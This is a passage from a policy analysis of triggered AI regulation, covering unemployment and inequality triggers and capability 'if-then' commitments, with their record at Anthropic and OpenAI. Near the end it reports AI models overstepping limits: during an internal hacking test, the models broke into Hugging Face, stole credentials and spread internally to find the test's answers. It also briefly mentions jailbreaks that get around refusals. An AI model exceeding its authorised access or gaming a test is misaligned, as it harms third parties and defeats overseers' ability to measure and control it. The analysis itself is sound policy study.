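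Companies therefore need both a published response and a way to predict whether the condition will be met. They can watch an unemployment rate approach a threshold month by month, but they can't do the same if activation depends on an official's judgement that harm has become serious.

A sudden, heavy response is also likely to deter more investment than its average cost suggests. Handley and Limão find that a large part of the effect on trade came from uncertainty about the tariff rather than its expected level. Exporters would have traded more under a steady tariff equal to the average they expected. By the same reasoning, a 20% chance of a levy of 60 may discourage more projects than a certain levy of 12. A trigger whose response rises gradually from a low level should deter less investment than one that imposes the full burden at once, even if companies expect to pay the same amount on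 average.

### When the anticipation effect is the purpose

Companies that expect a policy to activate may prevent harm at a reasonable cost, which is the policy's purpose. The same trigger can also have the drawback of stopping useful activity that would have done no harm, and it can cause reactions that preserve innovation but leave people less safe.

| Reaction to an inactive trigger | Effect on innovation | Effect on harm |
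|---|---|---|
| Drops a harmless product | Lost | None |
| Drops a dangerous product | Lost | Falls |
| Adds safeguards | Slightly more expensive | Falls |
| Releases a product early to avoid the rule | Brought forward | May rise |
| Stops testing or reporting | Unchanged | Harder to detect |

The early release in the fourth row has a precedent in North Carolina. Lueck and Michael report that after state regulators proposed stricter rules on draining wetlands in 1999, landowners drained 15 to 20 times the usual annual area within a few months. A trigger with a visible threshold could cause a similar rush to release products as the indicator approaches the threshold, especially if the response exempts products already on the market.

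In the earlier worked example, a perfect trigger lost its advantage once the anticipation cost *a* reached 6, but *a* could also be negative. Expected harm in the first period was 12. If the prospect of the rule led developers to spend 1 on safeguards that prevented a quarter of that harm, or 3, *a* would be −2. If developers instead abandoned harmless projects worth 7, *a* would be 7 and the permanent rule would be better than the trigger, even if the trigger never activated by mistake.

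A company's main reaction to an inactive trigger depends partly on how much control it has over the indicator. No single company can noticeably change the national unemployment rate, so a tax triggered by it gives companies little reason to protect jobs, but they still consider the expected tax when they invest. The effect of anticipating the tax is then mostly a drawback, unless the government also wants to slow automation. A developer has far more influence over what tests of its own model will find, so a capability trigger gives it a stronger reason to keep dangerous abilities out of the model, but also a better opportunity to avoid discovering them.

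## Triggers tied to unemployment and inequality

Unemployment and incomes are convenient indicators for a trigger because governments already measure them. Three recent proposals would use these indicators to determine when to compensate people for AI's effects on jobs and pay.

### Inequality insurance

*The AI Age Requires Inequality Insurance*, which Ayres, Edlin and Shiller published in Project Syndicate in December 2023, builds on the Rising-Tide Tax System that Shiller proposed with Burman and Rohaly in 2006. Like the earlier system, it would adjust taxes on the top 1% each year to keep their share of after-tax income from rising. It adds the argument that AI could raise inequality quickly, and that regulation can't remove this risk without also giving up AI's productivity gains.

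The tax rate depends on how far inequality rises. If the top 1% receive a share s of all income before tax, and the government wants to hold them to a share s* by taxing them and paying the money to everyone else, the rate is

1 − s*/s

The version in the Gulf Times considers a country where the top 1% earn 20% of pre-tax income, roughly the world average. If AI raised their share to 100%, it would take an 80% tax on their income to restore the old pre-tax distribution, and funding the government would take more. If their share rose only to 25%, the tax rate needed would be 20%, and if it rose to 40%, the rate would be 50%.

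Ayres and colleagues admit that very high tax rates could discourage work. In extreme cases they would accept partial insurance, like a policy with a deductible. Suppose the government let the top 1% keep 30% of total income instead of 20%. If their pre-tax share reached 40%, their tax rate would fall from 50% to 25%. If it reached 100%, the rate would fall only from 80% to 70%. A deductible therefore lowers the rate least in the catastrophic case, where the plan is weakest. Ayres and colleagues think that case is unlikely and that full or nearly full insurance would be possible otherwise.

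### The AI Dividend

Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who ran for Congress in 2026, announced an "AI Dividend" in April of that year. Axios' *Alex Bores rolls out "AI dividend" plan to share AI wealth* quotes a campaign memo that describes payments beginning "if and when AI meaningfully displaces American workers". In *AI Is Moving Fast*, Bores lists three alternative conditions: a sustained fall in labour force participation (the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one), a squeeze on wages in affected sectors, or rapid AI-driven productivity growth without matching job growth. He gives no figure for any of them. Once the plan is triggered, money would go to direct payments, retraining and education, and public oversight of AI.

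Part of the money would come from a "modest" token tax on commercial AI use. The tax would pay for a large dividend only if AI use became enormous. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2025) counts about 275 million American civilians aged 16 or over outside institutions, so paying each $1,000 a year would cost $275 billion. AI sales would have to reach $2.75 trillion for a 10% tax to raise that much. Bores would also change the tax code, which lets companies write off AI investment but charges them payroll taxes for hiring people.

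The third source is warrants in leading AI companies, which are rights to buy shares at a fixed price well above today's. If a share trades at 100 and the fixed price is 300, the warrant pays nothing unless the share passes 300, and it pays 200 if the share reaches 500. Warrants therefore act as a small trigger, but their payout depends on share prices rather than on how many people need compensation. An AI company might become very valuable by making workers more productive, and the warrants would then pay out although few people need compensation. Or competition might keep AI companies' profits low while their customers cut jobs, and the warrants might then pay little or nothing when many people need compensation.

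The government would also have to obtain the warrants before any harm occurred. Bores argues that demanding a stake is far harder once companies have captured the gains. Existing shareholders would bear the cost of the warrants from the start, though it would be much smaller than the cost of Senator Bernie Sanders's unconditional plan. That plan would have the government take half of every company with annual AI revenue of at least $200 million, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026).

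### Anthropic's three levels

In June 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published an economic policy framework that uses the unemployment rate as its "primary trigger" (Anthropic, 2026). The latest US rate at the time was 4.3% (Fortune, 2026).

At about 5% unemployment, Anthropic recommends training grants, wage insurance (a temporary top-up for people who take worse-paid jobs), tax credits for companies that retain and redeploy workers, and investment accounts that give every American a stake in the economy. At about 10%, it recommends longer unemployment benefits and payments for people whose benefits have run out. It would also support rules and incentives that slow the replacement of workers, provided they apply to all firms, because a firm that slows down alone loses business to its competitors.

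The third level is unemployment "exceeding historical peaks". Gizmodo takes this to mean more than 25%, about the rate in the Great Depression, but the highest monthly rate since 1948 was 14.8%, in April 2020. Anthropic expects long-term income support would then be necessary and lists possible ways to pay for it, including higher capital gains taxes, consumption taxes and levies on AI use. It says it is not yet ready to advocate specific policies for this case.

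| | Inequality insurance | AI Dividend | Anthropic's framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indicator | Top 1%'s share of after-tax income | Participation, wages, or productivity without job growth | Unemployment rate, with other signals alongside |
| Threshold | Current share | Not stated | About 5%, about 10%, above past peaks |
| Response | Higher taxes on the top 1% | Direct payments, retraining, AI oversight | Training, then longer benefits, then lasting income support |
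| Funding | Pays for itself | Token tax, warrants, tax reform | Mostly undecided |
| Activation | Automatic | Meant to be automatic | Mostly advisory |

Only inequality insurance is specific enough to run without further decisions. Bores wants economic conditions to activate the payments instead of political discretion, and told Semafor that they should "automatically kick in". But somebody still has to decide how long a decline must last to count as "sustained" and which productivity gains are AI-driven. Anthropic's framework is advice on what Congress should do at each level. The main exception is unemployment insurance, which Anthropic suggests extending automatically and in the same way in every state.

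Much of Anthropic's first level is not contingent. Anthropic wants the investment accounts to start before disruption is visible, because savings take time to grow. At a return of 5% a year, $1,000 becomes about $1,160 after three years and $2,650 after 20. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* also lists measures that are useful whatever happens, such as better labour statistics and faster benefit systems.

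The second and third proposals are not entirely independent. Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi (2026) report in *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* that political groups partly funded by Anthropic spent over $10 million supporting Bores, while a group backed by OpenAI investors spent $7.6 million against him. Anthropic's openness to a levy on AI use is therefore weak evidence that the rest of the industry would accept one.

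### Why payments suit a harm trigger

The US labour force is about 170 million people, so a rise in unemployment from today's 4% to 10% would put about 10 million more Americans out of work. A rule that took effect at 10% and slowed further layoffs would not help those 10 million people, but a payment could still reach them.

This changes the earlier worked example, in which a perfect trigger cost 14 because it prevented none of the first period's harm. Suppose the government can compensate for half of that harm afterwards, and that each unit of money it raises costs the economy 0.3 units in lost output. The trigger's expected cost then falls to 9.8, below the 12 for a rule that applies at once and ends if research shows no danger. The trigger also stays cheaper than the permanent rule until the harm per period reaches about 138, instead of 90.

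Half may be optimistic, because losing a job harms people beyond the wages they miss while unemployed. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026), in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, review research in which laid-off workers earned less for years afterwards, and those displaced by technology lost more than others. Ten years after mechanical switches replaced telephone operators, the former operators tended to be in lower-paid occupations or out of work. Among men with long service, deaths rose sharply in the year after a job loss and were still higher two decades later.

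Money also can't fully replace work. Dynan and colleagues describe an experiment in a refugee camp in which employment improved people's wellbeing more than cash alone, and two-thirds of those employed were willing to keep working for a time without pay.

### Automatic benefits compared with Congress

The United States has had a trigger for extending unemployment benefits since 1970. Most states pay benefits for 26 weeks, and the Extended Benefits programme adds 13 or 20 weeks when a state's unemployment passes a legal threshold. The programme rarely activates because the thresholds are very strict and states have a lot of freedom to opt out of the easier ones. Congress has instead passed temporary extensions in every recession for decades.

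Chodorow-Reich, Ganong and Gruber (2022), in *Should We Have Automatic Triggers for Unemployment Benefit Duration*, tested whether other triggers would have worked better. They simulated the working lives of individuals in each state, using official data on how often people move between employment, unemployment and inactivity. They then calculated who would have received extended benefits between 2001 and 2015 under 18 trigger designs.

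Some designs depended only on the level of a state's unemployment rate. One added 26 weeks of benefits at 6.5%, 39 at 7.5% and 52 at 8.5%. Other designs added an early trigger, the Sahm rule, named after the economist Claudia Sahm. It activates when the three-month average of the unemployment rate rises half a percentage point above its lowest value in the previous 12 months.

An early trigger is attractive because national unemployment did not pass 6.5% until October 2008, ten months into the Great Recession. But in the simulation, adding the Sahm rule never concentrated benefits on weaker labour markets, because the rule can activate while unemployment is still low.

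Applying the rule to each state separately caused many false alarms, partly because early state figures are unreliable. Unemployment often stayed level or fell in the six months after the trigger activated. When the trigger used the national rate, state unemployment never fell over the next six months, and in about half of cases it rose by at least one percentage point. Chodorow-Reich and colleagues therefore prefer a national trigger, although the benefits are partly meant to address local job losses.

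The comparison with Congress is less favourable to triggers. According to the Becker Friedman Institute's summary of the study, the temporary extensions "compare favorably" with common proposals for automatic ones. For a similar total cost, Congress gave more of the help when jobs were scarcest. In recessions, Congress has acted once the harm appeared, even if Gould and Van Loo are right that it neglects future risks. In the worked example's terms, q was already high for plain waiting, so a trigger would add less. Congress has no such record with a tax on AI, and a slow loss of jobs might not alarm it as a sudden recession does.

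Congress was worse at keeping the benefits going. Emergency benefits lapsed seven times between 2002 and 2012, and in January 2014 the maximum extension fell from 67 weeks to none. In MIT Economics' *Economists weigh a new approach to unemployment insurance*, the economist Jonathan Gruber, one of the study's three authors, says the advantage of automatic triggers is that "you resolve uncertainty". Families can plan their spending and job search if they know how long benefits will last.

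The rule for switching off matters for the same reason. Suppose a worker has drawn six of 26 extra weeks of benefits when the state's unemployment rate drops below 6.5%. The worker loses the remaining 20 weeks at once under a "hard landing", but keeps some or all of them under a "soft landing".

Using a simulation, Chodorow-Reich and colleagues estimate that automatic benefits would cost almost nothing extra, assuming Congress would otherwise keep passing extensions. Official cost estimates instead compare a bill with current law, so the same trigger looks expensive. An AEI report objects to a proposal by Senators Ron Wyden and Michael Bennet to revive pandemic-style benefits whenever unemployment passed certain levels. It finds that such triggers would have significantly expanded federal payments in both the Great Recession and the pandemic, when benefits already cost $900 billion. The two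 findings are compatible because the simulation covers how long benefits last and ends in 2015, while the senators' plan would have revived the pandemic's broader expansions.

### AI or a recession?

US unemployment reached 10% in October 2009 after a financial crisis unrelated to AI, so a trigger set at that level could activate when AI had not caused the job losses. Whether this is a problem depends on which policy the trigger activates. Unemployment insurance would still help people who need it, whatever the reason they lost their jobs. A token tax, however, would burden an industry that had not caused the job losses, and investors would account for that possibility beforehand.

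The United States has tried to pay workers according to the cause of their job loss. From 1962, Trade Adjustment Assistance helped people who had lost jobs to international trade. Workers aged 50 and over could receive half the difference between their old and new wages for up to two years. Dynan and colleagues expect AI's role in a job loss to be especially hard to establish because AI affects so much of the economy. They also ask whether it would be fair to help people displaced by AI but not people displaced by another technology. One compromise they suggest is to look for mass layoffs, shrinking occupations or large drops in earnings, which officials can verify without proving the cause.

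AI could also cause a recession. If many people lose their income, they spend less, and companies that have never used AI lose customers and cut jobs too. Fortune notes that Anthropic's model of AI's economic effects leaves out business cycles and this fall in spending.

Researchers can compare occupations that are more and less exposed to AI. Anthropic cites US evidence that employment has grown more slowly among entry-level workers in the most exposed occupations. This comparison removes the effect of a recession that hits all occupations equally, but it also leaves out jobs lost indirectly because AI reduces spending everywhere. It can therefore help show that AI is affecting employment, but it understates the total effect.

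Inequality insurance mostly avoids this problem. It is meant to limit inequality whatever the cause, so a rise in the top 1%'s share is itself the harm, and nobody has to decide how much of the rise came from AI.

### Late, revised and missing figures

Even a good indicator may be wrong when first published. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026) first reported that the US economy had gained 165,000 jobs in October 2026. A month later, PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) reported that revisions had removed 78,000 jobs from the September and October totals. A trigger based on the first figure could activate, or fail to activate, because of an error that statisticians correct within weeks.

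Sometimes no unemployment rate is available. Fox Business' *US added 64K jobs in November after losing 105K in October* reports that the 43-day government shutdown in 2025 left the Bureau of Labor Statistics unable to produce one for October. A trigger law needs a rule for such a month, such as using the previous rate or a second indicator.

Income figures take much longer. The Congressional Budget Office data on tax rates by income group that Dynan and colleagues used in July 2026 ended in 2022. With a similar delay, officials would not learn until 2030 how unequal incomes were in 2026. To set the top rate every year, the tax authority would have to use forecasts or early samples of tax returns and correct its mistakes later.

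The payments can also arrive late. During the pandemic, many states ran their unemployment insurance on outdated systems and took months to introduce emergency extensions. In the worked example, a delay of half a period adds 5 to a trigger's expected cost, so improving these systems in advance could help as much as choosing a better indicator.

### What the unemployment rate misses

The unemployment rate counts people as unemployed only if they are looking for work. Rainey (2026) reports in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* that the US economy lost 6,000 jobs in November 2026, but unemployment fell from 4.1% to 4.0%. The rate fell because the labour force shrank by 178,000.

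The same pattern holds over the whole year. Participation fell from 62.5% in November 2025 to 61.8% in November 2026, according to Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026). Unemployment fell from about 4.6% to 4.0%, but the share of adults with a job also fell, from 59.6% to about 59.3%. If participation had stayed at 62.5% and no more people had found work, unemployment would now be about 5.1%, slightly above Anthropic's first threshold.

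None of this shows that AI is pushing people out of work. The economist Dean Baker, quoted by Xinhua, says that with almost no net immigration, recent job growth of 47,000 a month is enough to keep unemployment from rising. Other economists in Rainey's article disagree about whether the labour market is strong or stagnant. One thinks almost everyone who wants a job has one, and another thinks productivity growth is making up for slow hiring.

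All three of Bores's indicators may have moved in the direction that would activate the dividend. Labor force participation is down, hourly wages rose by 3% in a year when prices rose by 3.7%, and the economy is growing with little hiring. These figures are national, though, and Bores wants to track wages in affected sectors and productivity gains from AI. Without thresholds, the same data could mean that the dividend should already have started or that it is far from starting.

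Thresholds also have to allow for chance variation in the surveys. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' tests for November 2025, a change in labor force participation had to be about 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points to be statistically significant. The 0.7-point fall over the past year is large enough, but the 0.1-point fall in the latest month and the slip in the share of adults with a job are both too small.

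If any one of several indicators can activate a trigger, it misses less real harm but has more false alarms. Suppose each indicator detects real harm 60% of the time and gives a false alarm 20% of the time, independently of the others. In the worked example, a trigger with one indicator has an expected cost of 19.6. If either of two indicators can activate it, the trigger catches 84% of real harm, has a false alarm 36% of the time, and has an expected cost of about 18.5. Requiring both raises the expected cost to 20.7, because the trigger then misses most real harm. Adding a third indicator, any of which can activate the trigger, leaves the expected cost at about 18.5. Real indicators tend to move together, which makes extra ones even less useful.

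### Which thresholds a moderate disruption would reach

Dynan and colleagues describe four illustrative scenarios, without probabilities, for how AI might change the US economy over 30 years. In the first, AI raises everyone's income by the same percentage. In the second, all of the extra income goes to the richest fifth, but nobody loses work. The third adds job losses that, over a decade, raise unemployment and lower labor force participation by 1 percentage point each. In the fourth, growth is faster, its gains go only to owners of capital, and after three decades unemployment is 2 points higher and participation 4 points lower.

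The table applies these changes to the November 2026 figures. The fourth column shows what the unemployment rate would be if everyone who left the labour force had kept looking for work. The last column shows the extra tax needed to hold the top 1% to their old share of income, assuming that they start with 20% and the richest fifth with 55%, and that gains within the richest fifth are divided in proportion to existing incomes.

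| Scenario | Unemployment | Participation | Unemployment if nobody stopped looking | Extra tax on the top 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone gains | 4.0% | 61.8% | 4.0% | None |
| Only the richest fifth gain | 4.0% | 61.8% | 4.0% | 10% |
| Only the richest fifth gain, some jobs lost | 5.0% | 60.8% | 6.5% | 10% |
| Only capital owners gain, many jobs lost | 6.0% | 57.8% | 12.1% | 17% or more |

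Even the last scenario, which Dynan and colleagues call "major permanent job displacement", leaves unemployment well below Anthropic's second threshold. It would also not activate the bill that Senate Democrats introduced in October 2026, which extends benefits when unemployment reaches 8.5%. The most sensitive design in the unemployment insurance simulation, which starts at 5.5%, would add 13 weeks of benefits. The Sahm rule would not be triggered, because unemployment would rise by at most a tenth of a percentage point a year.

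The third scenario barely reaches Anthropic's lowest level, at which the company says the headline numbers "look normal". Yet it would affect about 3 million people at any given time. By comparison, competition from China eliminated 1.5 to 2 million US manufacturing jobs between 2000 and 2007.

Unemployment triggers are better suited to a sudden shock than to a slow decline of the same size. When an occupation shrinks slowly, some of its workers retire and young people choose other careers, but a sudden fall in demand puts many people out of work at once. Lowering the threshold to 5% would catch more of the slow decline, but US unemployment has averaged over 5% since 1948, so the trigger would often be active for reasons unrelated to AI. A threshold for the share of adults who are employed would work better, especially if it covered only those aged 25 to 54, so that an ageing population did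 not activate it.

Inequality insurance takes effect in all three unequal scenarios, including the one without job losses. Its weakness is that taxing the top 1% does not by itself get enough money to live on to people who have lost work. Ayres and colleagues accept that the tax would have to fund another program, such as a basic income or wage subsidies.

The last scenario also makes a response harder to fund from existing taxes. It has twice as much extra productivity growth as the second scenario but reduces federal debt by the same amount, 49% of annual output after 30 years. Dynan and colleagues assume that the government would collect about 15% of the extra income when it all goes to capital, and about 26% in the second scenario. This supports Bores's and Anthropic's interest in new revenue sources, whether or not a token tax is the best one.

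### The case for better insurance now

Some researchers think policy on job losses shouldn't wait for AI to cause harm. The Economic Policy Institute's *A pro-worker AI policy playbook* recommends higher, longer-lasting unemployment benefits with wider eligibility, regardless of why people lose their jobs. *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation*, published by the Washington Center for Equitable Growth, argues that uncertainty about AI "is no excuse" for failing to help workers today.

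This objection challenges the reason for using a trigger. An unconditional rule on AI may slow innovation even if no harm occurs, but better unemployment insurance places no special burden on AI developers. Waiting for more information also doesn't help if it would not change the decision. Someone who loses a job to a factory closure needs an income as much as someone replaced by AI. Unemployment benefits usually replace about half of a worker's former wage, up to a cap, and many gig workers get nothing.

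One reply is that the right level of benefits depends on how scarce jobs are. Research cited by Dynan and colleagues finds that unemployed people search harder and accept lower wages as their benefits near an end. That is a reason to limit benefits when jobs are plentiful, but searching harder achieves little when jobs are scarce. Anthropic cites evidence that longer benefits did little to discourage job search during the Great Recession and the pandemic. A trigger can therefore make benefits more generous in a weak labour market without paying for that generosity all the time. This supports adding a trigger to a decent basic system, but it doesn't justify leaving the basic system as it is.

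Another reply is that a lasting loss of jobs would need a different policy from a temporary one. Anthropic warns that some measures that help in a short disruption tie income more closely to employment, which could make matters worse if there is permanently less work. Keeping the choice open is valuable because governments don't yet know which problem they will face.

*Resilient by Design* (Marinescu, 2025) proposes immediate help for workers displaced by AI and a small payment to everybody. The first program, "AI Adjustment Insurance", would give displaced workers longer benefits, retraining and wage insurance. The second, a "Digital Dividend", would be financed by a tax on the digital sector, and the government could raise the payment if jobs became scarce across the economy.

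The insurance half would still have to establish who lost a job because of AI. The Economic Policy Institute lists eligibility among the difficulties of any separate AI programme, along with the risk that Congress fails to renew it. This has already happened to Trade Adjustment Assistance, whose authorisation lapsed, so people who lost jobs to trade after June 2022 can't claim. The dividend avoids the eligibility problem by paying everyone, but it gives less to those who have lost most than insurance would. The digital sector would also pay the tax from the start, even if AI never reduced employment. But the government would already have a system for collecting the tax and sending out the money, so in an emergency it would only need to change the amount.

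## Triggers tied to dangerous capabilities and incidents

Because nobody can compensate people who died in a catastrophe, proposals about catastrophic risk usually rely on capability triggers, which can activate before anyone is hurt. In the worked example with harm of 600 per period, a perfect harm trigger had an expected cost of 122, against 20 for the permanent rule. A perfect capability trigger, which would impose the rule before release only if the system was dangerous, would have an expected cost of 4, plus the cost of testing.

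How much of this advantage survives depends on the test. If the test catches a dangerous system with probability q, and nobody stops the harm from a system it misses, the expected cost is

4 + 236(1−q)

The capability trigger then beats the permanent rule only if it misses fewer than about 7% of dangerous systems. With harm of 60 it could miss up to 80% of them, so the worst harms require much more accurate tests. A backup harm trigger that stopped the harm after one period would help a little, since the test could then miss almost 14%.

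### From a dangerous capability to a pause

In the Carnegie Endowment primer, Karnofsky works through one if-then commitment, about a model that could replace a human expert advising on chemical or biological weapons. Few people have that expertise, and very few of them want to use it. A model that gave the same advice to any determined user would greatly increase the number of people able to cause mass casualties.

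The commitment first describes the capability, which Karnofsky calls a "tripwire". In this case, it is the ability to guide a malicious person with moderate time and money, but no deep expertise, to a substantial chance (perhaps more than 10%) of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon.

Nobody can run the experiment that would settle whether a model has this capability. Testers can approximate it by having volunteers attempt harmless laboratory tasks of similar difficulty with the model's help, but this is slow and expensive. More often, they ask the model questions that are much easier than the real task. A model that does badly is probably far from the threshold, but doing well doesn't show that it is close. Tests can also miss a capability that appears only with better prompts or extra tools, or overstate a model's skill if it has memorised the answers.

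As models improve, easy tests stop being reassuring. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, therefore proposes "limit evals", the hardest tests a company could run for a dangerous capability within a year or so. If a model passes one, the company has no practical way left to show that the model lacks the capability, so it should act as if the model probably has it.

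Because tests are imperfect, the commitment can include a safety margin and apply once results suggest that the capability is near. A margin produces more false alarms but fewer missed ones. In the example with harm of 600, cutting missed alarms from 6% to 3% saves about 7, which would justify the margin even if false alarms became 44 percentage points more common. With harm of 60, the same cut would justify an increase of only about 4 points.

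The response has two parts because there are two ways around a model's refusals. Users can find jailbreaks, patterns of dialogue that get the model to break its rules, so the company may release it only where a determined person would reliably fail to get the advice. Anyone who obtains the weights can remove the refusals, so the company must also store the model where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal it. A company that can't do both should not release the model or even keep it. Karnofsky adds that in practice this probably means pausing development once there are warning signs.

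### What happens below the threshold

Karnofsky writes that such a commitment, if well designed and kept, would reduce the risk without affecting models that lack the capability. This claim needs qualifications similar to those for the argument that an inactive trigger imposes no burden. Companies have to test models that turn out to be harmless, and safety margins are designed to catch some models that lack the capability. Companies also have to prepare well before any model reaches the threshold, since strong security for model weights takes a lot of planning. According to the primer, Anthropic had to hire many more people in security and related teams to have a reasonable chance of being ready. Karnofsky regards this preparation as a benefit of the commitment, and it is a useful anticipation effect, but the company pays for it even if no model ever reaches the threshold.

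Developers who publish their weights could lose much more. Since anyone can strip the safeguards from a published model, a commitment might forbid publishing a model once it has the dangerous capability. Karnofsky leaves open whether that would be worthwhile, because a risk might be large enough to justify better security at a company but not to justify giving up the benefits of open models.

The choice of thresholds also limits the burden. Karnofsky looks for threats with a nontrivial chance of causing more than $100 billion of damage, or a substantial chance of causing more than $10 billion, even after society has reacted. Fraud is a doubtful candidate because early cases would lead banks to improve their detection before losses grew too large. Karnofsky also leaves out risks that cheap, quick measures could remove, arguing that companies should take them as soon as the risk seems somewhat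 plausible. This matches the earlier comparison of reporting duties with bans, where a trigger was worth having only for the expensive rule.

Karnofsky provisionally identifies six capabilities that meet these criteria. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, two concern cyberattacks, and the other two are much cheaper mass persuasion and the automation of AI research. He offers the list as a sketch and does not fully analyze how likely each catastrophe is.

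Karnofsky concedes several limits. If dangerous capabilities arrive within a few years, the tests and safeguards may not be ready. Voluntary promises will not stop companies from racing for large commercial opportunities, so the framework eventually needs regulation and probably international agreements. Until then, a company might include an escape clause that lets it abandon the commitment if a less careful competitor is close to building a more capable model. The framework also suits sudden catastrophes better than harm that builds up through many small incidents, as job losses mostly do. People may handle such gradual harm better by reacting as they notice it.

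### How much evidence should activate a rule

A capability trigger imposes burdens before anyone has been hurt, so its supporters can still disagree about how strong the evidence should be. The argument became heated over SB 1047, a California bill on advanced AI that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Newsom wanted an approach based on empirical evidence, and members of Congress who opposed the bill wrote that there was little scientific evidence of mass casualties from advanced models.

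That September, Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2024) argued in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* that "highly committal policy" should meet a high evidentiary standard, because a law might otherwise do more harm than good. They also proposed a blueprint that maps conditions, including model capabilities and demonstrated harms, to candidate responses. Like Karnofsky, they hoped that people who disagree about the risks could still agree on the responses.

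The blueprint is a plan for contingency triggers that, as the newsletter Transformer pointed out, closely resembles if-then commitments. Transformer also noted that asking for evidence of catastrophic harm is a problem because, ideally, such evidence will never exist. A capability trigger avoids this problem by accepting a test result as the evidence. Transformer concluded that anyone committed to evidence-based regulation should be willing to name concrete triggers, and that people who refuse may want no regulation at all.

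In a longer reply, *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Stephen Casper and colleagues argue that the available evidence is biased towards harms that are easy to measure and have happened before. Companies also choose what to disclose. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on why its Bing chatbot had threatened users in 2023. A good record can mislead too, as it did before the space shuttle Challenger exploded on its tenth launch. A shuttle that fails one time in ten still has a 39% chance of completing nine launches safely.

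Casper and colleagues also compare the calls for more evidence with the campaigns that delayed rules on tobacco and fossil fuels. They note that the Bommasani article did not disclose that five of its 17 authors had ties to AI or other technology companies. Readers should know about such ties, but they don't show that the argument is wrong, and people without such ties have made the same argument.

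In their reply, Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which restricts what companies may do, from process regulation, which makes companies document, test and report. They accept that limited knowledge can be a reason to postpone substantive regulation, but think it is a reason to adopt process regulation, because these rules produce the missing evidence. They list 15 such measures, including registration of advanced models, outside risk assessments, protection for whistleblowers and incident reports. Without a duty to document dangers, companies have a reason not to write them down, since a written warning can later help the other side in court. Figueroa and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about firms that avoid investigating their own products.

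The two groups disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Bommasani and colleagues also want more transparency, reports of adverse events and early-warning tests, and say that a registry of capable models might help. They are less definite about which of these the law should require. Casper and colleagues consider the milestones attached to the blueprint too vague to tell when anyone has met them, and worry that opponents of regulation could use the milestones to delay it.

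How certain a government should be before it restricts a model depends on how much harm the model could cause. In the worked example, a rule was better than no policy when the chance of danger was above one in six, but with harm of 600 the cut-off falls to one in 60. A single high standard for all committal policy would therefore be too strict for the worst risks. It makes more sense to be strict about the quality of the evidence than about the probability it has to establish, and good evidence need not come from past harm. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) counts modelling, simulations and adversarial testing as evidence, along with observed harm.

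### What companies did at their own thresholds

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was an early test of this kind of trigger. By 2024 the company had promised a higher level of protection, called ASL-3, for any model that substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse. Anthropic would have to take strong measures against misuse and secure the model's weights so that criminals would be unlikely to steal them and states would find it expensive to do so. If these protections were not ready, Anthropic would pause.

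In May 2025, Anthropic activated ASL-3 when it released Claude Opus 4. It could no longer rule out, as it had for earlier models, that the model had crossed the threshold for help with weapons, though it had not established that it had. It added classifiers that block dangerous conversations about weapons, and more than 100 security controls. The safety margin worked roughly as Karnofsky had described, because Anthropic treated uncertainty as a reason to act. But days before the release, Anthropic had also narrowed the security standard to exclude sophisticated attacks by insiders. It met the standard on time partly because it could change what the standard required.

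Anthropic did not have to stop in this case because it had the safeguards ready, and it could sell the model as planned. In February 2026, version 3 of the policy dropped the promise to pause whenever safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic now separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and publishes a safety roadmap and regular risk reports. It argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It also found that tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a threshold.

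Karnofsky had conceded both problems in 2024. The competition argument is serious, but it applies to any company that is not far ahead of its rivals, so a promise to pause that makes an exception for it would rarely bind. Investors and governments that had relied on the original promise also learned that a company can withdraw its promised response before the condition is met.

The new risk reports are reassuring only if Anthropic's methods would detect a high risk. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the risk is high. If the methods would detect a high risk nine times in ten, a report of low risk lowers that chance to about 1%. If they would detect it only one time in ten, the report lowers it only to about 9%.

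OpenAI's thresholds faced a harder test in 2026, when the company rated GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for cyberattacks, its highest level. Under the framework Karnofsky described in 2024, OpenAI would release a model only if it was rated "medium" or below with safeguards in place, and would continue developing it only if it was rated "high" or below with them. In an April 2025 revision, OpenAI promised to halt development at the Critical level until it had specified adequate safeguards.

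OpenAI has nevertheless released GPT-6.2 Astra to the public. This does not necessarily break either version of the promise, because both allow a company to proceed if its safeguards reduce the risk enough. But the Critical level restricts OpenAI less than its name suggests, and OpenAI still decides whether the safeguards are good enough.

| Case | Promised beforehand | What the company did |
|---|---|---|
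| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 (2025) | ASL-3 safeguards, or a pause | Applied the safeguards on release, after narrowing the security standard |
| Anthropic, version 3 (2026) | A pause whenever safeguards are inadequate | Withdrew the promise and began publishing risk reports |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra models (2026) | A halt at the Critical level until it had specified adequate safeguards | Rated both models Critical and made GPT-6.2 Astra public |

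The record supports if-then commitments as a way to get safeguards built in time, but it gives much less support to the idea that a company will stop voluntarily when stopping would be expensive.

### The Hugging Face breach

A trigger can also depend on an incident, a specified event such as an accident, a theft of model weights or an AI system escaping from a test. If only events that have done damage count as incidents, the trigger is a harm trigger. A wider definition can activate the response earlier. An event in July 2026 showed how much the wording matters.

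Hugging Face runs a popular website for sharing AI models and data. Its *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) reported that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of its infrastructure. The system used a malicious dataset to run its own code, stole credentials and spread through several internal clusters over a weekend. The log of the attack contained more than 17,000 events. Hugging Face did not know who was responsible.

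Five days later, OpenAI said that the attackers were its own models and called the attack an "unprecedented cyber incident" (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*). The models had been taking an internal test of their hacking skills and looked for the answers at Hugging Face.

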